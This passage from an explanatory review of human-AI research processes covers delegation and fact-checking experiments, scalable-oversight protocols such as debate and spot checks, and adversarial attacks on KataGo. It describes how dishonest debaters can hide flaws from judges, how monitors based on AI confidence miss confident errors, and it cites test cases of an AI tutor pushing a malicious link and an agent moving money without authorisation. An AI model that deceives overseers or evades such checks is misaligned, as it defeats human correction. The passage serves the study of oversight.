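| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles) | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Three deception sets | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% |

Xu and colleagues report gains over unassisted people of 25 points on QuALITY, 10 on FACTS Search and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. On QuALITY, delegation only matched the AI alone, but people were asked to do just 0.5% of the subtasks, so the result is almost no evidence about the effect of human help.

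FACTS Search gives the strongest evidence for handing subtasks to people. Its questions often require several facts that a person can look up separately, and people received nearly half of the subtasks. The AI and people together answered 11 of the 20 questions correctly, while the AI alone answered 6 and unassisted people answered 9. On Humanity's Last Exam, the AI and people together solved two questions that neither had solved alone, including one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata. Xu and colleagues conclude that delegation works when a problem splits into independent parts.

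The GPQA questions often don't split that way. A chemistry problem may require fitting together several pieces of evidence about a molecule at once, and lay participants lack the knowledge to supply even one of them. On some questions the AI answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked nobody and was still wrong. The reported loss of 41.7 points is five questions out of 12. It may also be exaggerated, because the correct answer was always listed first, so anyone who tended to choose the first option would have raised the score of the people working alone.

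All 17 answers to the deception questions were wrong. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another conversation, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and checks on payments. The AI answered them all confidently, so the participant had no flagged question to answer. People who only read the conversations got 9 of the 17 right.

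### Fact-checking by confidence

Jain and colleagues had more success with one task, judging whether a chatbot's sentences were accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini, and trained fact-checkers supplied the reference verdicts. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to break a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about them and give a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, took the majority verdict, and used the share of attempts that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

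On the full set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 human raters, also recruited through Prolific, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts there and the AI's everywhere else improved the total by

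$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points},$$

from 87.7% to 89.3%. This gain was statistically significant. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which probably flatters the result a little, though other thresholds below 74% also gave a gain.

They then tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences, each on a separate group, and compared them with a group that got no help. The most effective method, showing only the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. No other form of help gave a significant improvement.

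Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did much better on sentences the AI had judged correctly, getting as many as 86% right, but significantly worse than people with no help on sentences it had misjudged. This is stronger evidence of overreliance than the two-answer experiment, because the AI's output made people's judgement worse. Raters who saw only the evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did no worse when it was wrong.

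Neither warning raters that the AI could be mistaken nor offering them a bonus for accuracy prevented overreliance. Raters also made the opposite error, rejecting some of the AI's correct verdicts even when they could see its full argument.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3%. However, some of these raters had already practised the task in the earlier experiments. When the researchers later repeated the comparison with practised raters, the combined system reached 90.3% when the raters had no AI help, and showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output made these raters less accurate. Practice therefore probably explains part of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%.

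### Why one study found more than the other

The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Rishub Jain was a lead author of both, and the FACTS Search questions are the most similar to the task in his earlier study. On the full FACTS Search test set of 180 questions, adding people raised the score from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost exactly the gain found in the earlier study. That is only three more correct answers, so the close match is partly luck.

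The other subjects brought the average down. The AI scored 32 points higher than people on puzzles and 24 points higher on graduate science, and people usually couldn't make up for missing knowledge in a few minutes. In the fact-checking study, the gap was 7 points, and the human raters could find the same web pages as the AI. People could help with some of the deception conversations, but the AI's confidence didn't predict which ones.

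The confidence measures also differed. Jain and colleagues' model searched for evidence again on each attempt, and disagreement between attempts was a fairly good sign that the model might be wrong. Xu and colleagues mainly used the confidence their model reported in its answers. They also tested agreement between answers, but it worked no better on deception.

Hundreds of hours of human work may add only a point or two of accuracy on average, but averages over separate questions understate what people could add to a search in which every step has to succeed. Suppose the three weak steps in the forty-step example were like the 280 uncertain sentences. With the AI's 60.5% accuracy on each, the project would succeed about 18% of the time. With the unassisted majority's 71.3%, it would succeed 30% of the time, and with 84.5%, half the time. This assumes independent errors and several people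 voting on each step, but it shows how a small average gain could matter a great deal if it falls on the weak steps.

### Results pooled from many experiments

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a *meta-analysis*, which statistically combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They expressed differences in performance as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. A $g$ of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

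People with AI did better than people alone (average $g$ = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (average $g$ = −0.23). According to *Confirmation bias*, the losses came in tasks that required a decision, while combinations gained in tasks that required people to create content.

Relative skill also mattered a lot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI, the combination beat either alone ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). This fits the idea of sending people only the steps they do better than the AI, although these experiments compared skill on whole tasks.

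Most of the AI systems in those experiments predate current language models, and the average loss was no longer clear when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) tested whether newer systems make better partners, using an almost entirely new set of studies, all with generative AI. Their October 2026 results combine 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers.

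The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$). Removing outlying experiments reduced this loss to $g = -0.20$. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, so for about nine in ten we cannot tell whether the people added anything to the AI.

More encouragingly for hybrid processes, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked 30 papers at each stage. Only peer-reviewed studies qualified, so many of the results will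 be about models that are no longer current.

The averages also hide very large differences between experiments. In the comparison with the better of people alone or the AI alone, Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 94% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than sampling error. A laboratory deciding whether to consult a chemist about one reaction can therefore learn little from the average of −0.35.

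### Experts on the steps that the AI fails

Adding human experts doesn't guarantee better results than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Their median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors worked on whole cases, at which GPT-4 was already better. Nobody had identified parts of the diagnosis where GPT-4 was weak and given the doctors only those.

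None of the experiments above had recognised experts do the steps that a strong AI gets wrong in a long task, which is the case that matters most for a hybrid process. The Minecraft experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest in design, and human advice improved results there far more than in either question-answering study. But the advisers were ordinary players, and the agent's failures were easy to spot. The need for help also depended on the task. When making a simple wooden sword, the agent always succeeded in the end, even if it asked for help only after five failures in a row.

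The evidence from software development involves more skilled people but weaker comparisons. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) studied developers who used a coding agent on real problems. They resolved 14 of 22 problems when they gave the agent expert knowledge, and 2 of 7 when they gave it only contextual information, such as the state of the code. If expert knowledge made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The developers also chose when to provide expert knowledge, and may have had more to offer on problems they already understood.

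In one coding task in *CentaurEval* (2025), old code and a vague requirement distracted the AI when it worked alone. When a person worked out what the task required and changed the approach, the AI improved on the idea and wrote most of the program. Human experts working alone often failed too, because they couldn't analyse the problem and write all the code within an hour. Participants in the data-science challenges covered by *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) also say they improved on the AI's models by adding rules from their field, such as the thresholds lenders use to judge credit risk. These are plausible accounts of how people and AI complement each other, but participants' explanations of their own success are not a controlled comparison.

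People rarely take over a step completely. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who worked with AI agents to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. Of 588 difficulties, 76% were resolved with human help, but people took over the work in only 0.7% of cases and edited part of it in another 3.2%. Far more often they supplied context, clarified what they wanted, diagnosed the problem or suggested another method. The 76% does not measure the value of the help, since some agents might have recovered without it.

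Expert knowledge can make results worse. *Buildrix* (2026) tested AI agents on building-engineering tasks, first with a well-structured request and then with written expert guidance added. Failed runs rose from 30 to 45 with the guidance. Some agents followed it too closely and considered fewer alternatives. In a task that required choosing a model, the guidance led agents to use more elaborate methods, and successful runs fell from 12 to 6 out of 18. The experts wrote this guidance in advance, without seeing where a particular agent was stuck, whereas an expert who answers a question during the search can respond to the actual problem.

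A better experiment would give the same research tasks to an AI alone, to the AI with experts doing the steps it struggles with, and to the AI with a different model doing those steps. The comparison with another model is important because a second attempt by either a person or a model can catch mistakes, so even a large improvement over the AI alone wouldn't show that the helper had to be human.

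## How few human judgements can check a very large search?

A search with a million steps may depend on more judgements than any group of experts could make. An AI can predict the experts' judgements instead, but someone then has to check that it predicted them correctly and used them properly. Theorists have worked out, under idealised assumptions, how many real human judgements such a check needs. The number can be very small, and in some protocols it is one.

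### A computation that asks people questions

The theory uses a human oracle much like Shahaf and Amir's. A plan is a computation $M$, which could be a page of written instructions. Anyone following the plan can ask the oracle $O$, which stands for human judgement, a yes-or-no question $u$ and get back $O(u)$, either 1 or 0. The plan's result on input $x$ is $M^O(x)$.

For example, a company might want to know whether it can safely sign a contract with 10,000 clauses. $M$ sends each clause to a lawyer and returns yes only if every clause is acceptable. Or a health agency might want to know whether the research literature supports a drug. $M$ sends each of 99 papers to an expert and returns the majority answer. If people answer every question, the contract plan needs 10,000 human answers and the drug plan needs 99.

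The AIs in these protocols can also consult $O$, but they do so by using what they learned in training to predict what a person would say. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that only the checker's questions go to real people, so only those add to the number of human judgements needed.

A good check needs two properties. *Completeness* means that if the AI's answer is right, an honest AI can get the check to accept it, whatever anyone else does. *Soundness* means that if the answer is wrong, no strategy has more than a small probability of getting it accepted. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a check can be complete by accepting every answer or sound by rejecting every answer.

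Computer scientists have known since around 1990 how a weak checker can verify a powerful machine's work on a precisely specified calculation. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems behind this become false once the calculation can consult a black box. Human judgement is a black box because nobody can write down the rule that produces it. Having two AIs compete is one way to get around this problem.

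### Following one line of argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue in front of a human judge. Both AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a person should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. All the possible arguments about all the possible destinations would form an enormous tree, but the judge follows only one path through it. If both AIs argue as well as possible, the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game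 between strong Go players is evidence about who chose the better opening.

Counting primes shows more exactly how this saves work. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims 78,500. The judge can't count them, but can ask Alice how many lie in each half of the range. If her two numbers add up to 78,500, at least one must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

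Irving and colleagues prove that when two AIs debate perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one AI's solution without an opponent's help can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

Perfect play is a strong assumption. Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. An honest debater may also need an impossible amount of computing, as Alice would if she had to count the primes below a 100-digit number instead of those below a million.

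### Writing the whole argument down

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires that the honest debater be able to win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with an unlimited amount. In a simple version, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges that step. For the contract, Alice gives a verdict on every clause, Bob names clause 6,214, and a lawyer reads that clause. The number of human answers stays the same however long the contract is.

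Brown-Cohen and colleagues use contracts as their example because misplaced commas have cost companies millions. If one clause in 10,000 is bad, a lawyer who checks 60 clauses at random will miss it 99.4% of the time.

The result extends to cases where human judgement varies and the same question can get different answers on different occasions. But people take part only during training. When the system is in use, the two AIs still debate without a judge, and Alice's output stands unless Bob finds a flaw.

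A later paper counts everything the judge has to read. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, the measure is *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. Suppose the calculation is a circuit of $s$ simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then three more bits, the gate's two inputs and its output. The total is

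$$\log_2 s + 3,$$

or about 23 bits for a million gates.

They prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. When the answer depends on every bit of the question, nobody can do much better, because a judge who reads $\ell$ bits can reach at most $2^\ell$ different places.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a judge needs to read around 20 bits of a debate about a question a million bits long, "regardless of the computational complexity". That figure is really the lower limit. If checking the debate takes a circuit with a trillion gates, their upper bound is 43 bits. This is still tiny, and nearly all of those bits tell the judge where to look. However, the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it leaves open how the count changes if some steps need human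 judgement.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. They changed the rules to fix several problems, but one remained, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They reported that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

A quick test shows that the product of two secret 300-digit primes isn't prime, but there is no known practical way to find its factors, and a widely used encryption method depends on this. Alice claims that the product is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both AIs can tell that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. Each time Bob picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones. To expose her, he would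 have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

If the number really were prime, an honest Alice could make the same ten claims, and Bob again couldn't fault any of them. The judge therefore can't conclude anything from Bob's failure to find a flaw. A similar problem could arise in research if an AI produced a very long analysis and another AI had good general reasons to doubt the conclusion but couldn't find the error.

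Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write down her whole argument. She can't write a line for each of roughly $10^{300}$ possible factors, so she can't make this argument. But the rule also excludes honest arguments that are too long to write out. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works, including the pieces that nobody disputes.

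### Asking Bob for probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, whose only job is to state probabilities. Alice can leave most of the argument unwritten without requiring Bob to find the flaw. The method first appeared in 2025, and a corrected version followed in July 2026 (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*).

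1. Alice answers the original question yes or no. Bob states his probability that the true answer is yes. The closer Bob's estimate is to Alice's answer, the better her chance of a small initial reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, and Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
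4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which determines whether the main claim would be true. Comparing this with Bob's earlier probability for the main claim gives Alice's reward.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. At the last level, a person judges the claim, and that judgement replaces the random draw.

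With $k$ levels still to go, Alice's reward for a round is

$$\rho^{-k}\, a\,(v-\hat p),$$

and Bob loses the same amount. Here $\hat p$ is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and $v$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Alice's verdict is $a$, which is $+1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number $\rho$ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument may be to errors. It also makes later rounds count for more, so that an honest Alice who finally exposes Bob gains more than she lost earlier.

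Suppose a short contract has ten clauses, one of them is bad, and neither AI can tell which. Alice claims that all ten are fine. Bob gives that claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one clause is bad, with each equally likely. Every single clause then has a 90% chance of being fine. Bob's numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. If she picks a clause and says that 90% is too low, the lawyer will agree with her nine times in ten. Her average reward for that final round is

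$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

She can't profit from hiding the flaw, even though Bob never finds it.

But suppose that all ten clauses are fine and Bob gives the same numbers dishonestly. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the contract and by only 10 about each clause. Alice can expose only the 10-point error. With 1,000 clauses, that error would shrink to a tenth of a point, so Bob could reject an honest argument with almost no penalty.

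The protocol therefore requires *stability*, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the main claim has at most a probability $\rho\,\varepsilon$ of being wrong. When every one of $q$ parts must be true, as in the forty-step project, $\rho$ has to be $q$, its highest possible value, so the project has $\rho = 40$. The literature review is much more stable. If two-thirds of the papers support the drug, overturning the majority requires errors in a sixth of all papers, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so $\rho = 4$ is enough.

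An unstable argument loses even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Mathematical proofs may be unstable in this sense, since one bad step can ruin the result. The researchers suggest using software to check mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

The 2026 version corrects the definition of stability. The 2025 version used conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), which caused an error in the main theorem. The new version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The two probabilities can differ greatly. In the ten-clause example, each clause on its own has a 90% chance of being fine, but if the other nine are fine, the tenth is certainly bad. So Bob's errors can look small in each clause but add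 up to a completely wrong verdict. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors for the new version, found and fixed the error.

With the new definition, an honest Alice with a stable argument that she can defend at every step earns an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. Whatever Alice does, some Bob can limit her average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly. The people running the training could therefore tell from her average reward whether she had learned to answer correctly.

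Bob's computing effort, relative to Alice's, includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion when a step has ten subclaims, so each step can have only a few. The result holds on average over many questions, not for each question separately. It also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody can run the procedure that the proof uses to construct him, because every step of that procedure needs the true answers.

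### Spot checks on a single AI

All of these protocols need an opponent who is about as capable as Alice and has a reason to contradict her. In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi examine whether people could check one AI without an opponent, starting from an earlier proof that this is impossible in general. In the contract example, if one AI says that all 10,000 clauses are fine and nobody argues against it, the only way to be sure is to read them all.

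It becomes possible if the result is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same even if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the human answers are wrong. The AI would then have to get many answers wrong to change the result, and a random check is likely to hit one of them. Suppose that at least 5% of the answers must be false. The chance that 60 random checks miss all the false ones is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046,$$

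or 4.6%. This is true whether the AI used a thousand human judgements or ten million. If only 1% of the answers had to be false, the same level of assurance would take about 300 checks.

Chen and colleagues' cryptographic version of the check has three main steps. The AI first lists every question and answer that its computation used, and locks the list with a short code that it can't later match to a different list. It then proves that $M$ reaches the claimed result with these answers. This step needs no human judgement, because the proof treats the answers as data. Finally, the checker picks random entries, and a person answers those questions. The AI has to lock the list before it learns which entries the checker will pick, or it could make only those entries correct.

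Checking the answers alone can miss a wrong conclusion, so the AI must also prove that the questions on its list are the ones $M$ would have asked. Suppose $M$ is supposed to ask whether each paper shows that the drug reduces deaths. An AI could instead list questions about whether the drug lowers blood pressure and answer them all truthfully. Every spot check would pass, but the conclusion could still be wrong.

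That is fairly simple if $M$ fixes all its questions in advance. In a search, however, later questions depend on earlier answers. To show that question 500 was the right one to ask, the AI may have to show that the previous 499 answers were right, but the checker wanted to avoid going through all those answers. Chen and colleagues handle this by working through the questions in levels, where each question can depend only on answers from earlier levels. The number of human answers then grows roughly as the number of levels divided by $\varepsilon$. The cryptographic version needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ answers, but it is secure only against an AI that lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

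Robustness is also harder to achieve in a search, which must reach the same final result even if one wrong answer sends it down a different branch with different questions. A search that abandons a promising branch because of one expert's answer will often fail this test. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

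Another solution is for whoever gives an answer to sign it digitally. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that a checker can then quickly verify any computation that uses the answers, without needing an opponent or a robust result. Signatures can also allow the check to be done without revealing confidential data, such as the medical records behind an assessment of someone's fitness to work. But a person must have answered and signed every question that the computation used, so this saves the checker's time but not the experts'. It would suit a hybrid process in which experts answer the questions anyway, and an outsider could confirm that the AI used their answers without altering them.

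### Spot checks inside a debate

A debate can use random checks too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol than prover-estimator debate for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

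Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the drug. If most of the papers actually don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so Bob has a 26% chance of picking a false one. If she says that 50 papers support it, a single false claim would change the result, and Bob's chance of picking it might be only 2%. Bob would then object that the argument is too sensitive. Li and colleagues think people should distrust a conclusion that depends on fuzzy judgements and would change if any one of them did. This is a sensible rule for evidence, but it means that Alice loses even when exactly 50 papers do support the drug.

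Bob picks some subclaims with higher probability than others. He solves an optimisation problem to find the probabilities that give him the best guaranteed chance of catching a false claim. That chance is at least $1/\rho$ at each level, and therefore at least $1/\rho^d$ over $d$ levels. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, there are 970,299 questions at the bottom after three levels. If $\rho = 4$, each debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least $1/64$. About 190 debates, each needing one human answer, would expose it with 95% probability.

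This protocol improves on the earlier one in two ways. It works for each question separately, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on Alice's. In this protocol, he only has to understand the structure of her argument, without knowing which part is false.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement remains a black box and the questions at the bottom are all different. Finding a flaw takes on the order of $\rho^d$ questions, including those Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say. Because Bob can make these predictions, one lawyer's answer can be enough for the contract, but he first has to go through all 10,000 clauses to find the one to show the lawyer.

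### People and models outside the theorems

All these results concern checking an answer, but Alice has to find it first. Li and colleagues assume that she can solve every subproblem in her argument, if necessary by consulting the oracle. That assumption is a problem at the steps a hybrid process hands to experts, because the AI has to ask an expert whenever it can't predict the expert's answer. The experts then have to answer questions during the search as well as the few needed for the check, and the theorems don't cover how to reduce this extra work.

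The theory also treats human judgement as correct by definition. If most lawyers misread a certain kind of clause, a perfect debate will confirm the misreading. Asking several people helps with careless mistakes but not with mistakes they share. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they would like future protocols to address.

A person must also be able to judge the last question without having followed the rest. In the software example, a dispute about a large program narrows to which version of a library is installed, which anyone can look up. Disputes in research may narrow to a much vaguer question, such as whether a statistical assumption is reasonable. Even in Ought's experiment with film reviews, people's judgements of single steps varied widely.

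Finally, real debaters are trained models, and training may not produce the strategies in the proofs. A Bob who is slightly too weak, or who has learned that agreeing with Alice is easier, provides much less protection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her current behaviour. Even then, an AI with several correct answers could pick the one that serves its own aims, and a debate about correctness wouldn't reveal it.

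The experiments so far are much more limited than the theory. In Irving and colleagues' original test, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a judge, which was a simple image classifier rather than a person. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%. In October 2026, Li and colleagues cited three experiments with language models, all from 2023 or 2024, as some evidence that debate helps certain limited AI judges. They also mentioned a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

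None of the 2026 papers on these protocols reports a test with human judges. The closest recent evidence is probably *Confirmation bias*, where specially designed help for human judges had no overall benefit. It is still unknown whether real language models can win honestly while a person reads only a few lines. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists a similar question first among its open problems.

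## How can a superhuman system still make mistakes in such a process?

Debates and spot checks are only worth doing if very capable AIs still make mistakes. In the forty-step example, the 37 steps that nobody else looks at make the project fail about 17% of the time, even with perfect experts. To cut that to 1%, the AI would have to improve from one error in 200 steps (99.5% reliability) to about one in 3,700.

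A superhuman system only has to be better than humans overall, so it can still fail badly in rare situations. Suppose an AI gets ordinary steps right 99.9% of the time but always fails at one kind of step, which comes up once in 250. It still gets 99.5% of all steps right. But about 14% of projects with 37 steps will contain at least one that it can't do, and trying again won't help, because it will fail in the same way each time.

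### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

The clearest real case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

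In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo.

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't simply come to imitate its opponent.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query this network but can't see inside it.
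3. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version or one that searches more.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

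So the researchers trained another adversary against the repaired KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes KataGo missing many chances to save the ring.

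| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 visits. At 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The same player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. By comparison, when the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, he received two extra stones. According to The Korea Times'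 *Humans strike back* (2026), he had studied the program for months and still couldn't say with confidence that he would beat it consistently with that advantage.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring trick was already under way. Soon the original adversary almost never won. But after more training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the trick.

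In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. This is a much harder test than replaying an old attack. The table gives results when the defended program used 65,536 visits.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
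| A different type of neural network | 78% |

In the alternating defence, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo, and so on. By the end, KataGo could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but it still lost 42% of its games to the last one. Every adversary used some version of the ring. People find the differences subtle, and none of the versions is noticeably harder to defend against.

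KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that it might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. To test this idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a different kind of network, a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. It reached the level of top human players but also lost to the ring. They now suspect training by self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own blind spot may never learn to correct it.

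A mixture of the two designs may help somewhat. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that it cut the attack's success from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 existing games from the original attack. Tseng and colleagues found that a fixed attack is easy to defend against, and the harder problem is defending against new ones.

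### How far the lesson extends

KataGo lost to an opponent that had trained against a fixed copy of it for thousands of processor-days. An AI working on a research problem, in chemistry for example, faces no such opponent. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A language model might have fewer such weaknesses because it learns from an enormous variety of human writing, whereas KataGo learned from its own games.

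Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be one of the easiest places to make an AI reliable. The rules are exact, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and on average the program plays far better than people. If being good on average doesn't make an AI reliable at Go, we shouldn't assume that it will in open-ended work.

A search can create some of the same pressure even without an opponent. Suppose an AI generates 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and its evaluator judges each one correctly 99% of the time. The evaluator will accept about ten good proposals and about ten bad ones, so about half of what it accepts is bad. Trying more proposals gives the search more chances to find one that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

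KataGo's confidence is the most worrying part for a hybrid process. Many amateurs could have told it to save the ring, but a rule that consults a person when the AI's confidence is low would not have consulted anyone, because KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. Its good record wouldn't have revealed the weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

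### Uneven skill in current models

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks an AI can do by how long they would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the equivalent length for 80% success. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and the gap depends on how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

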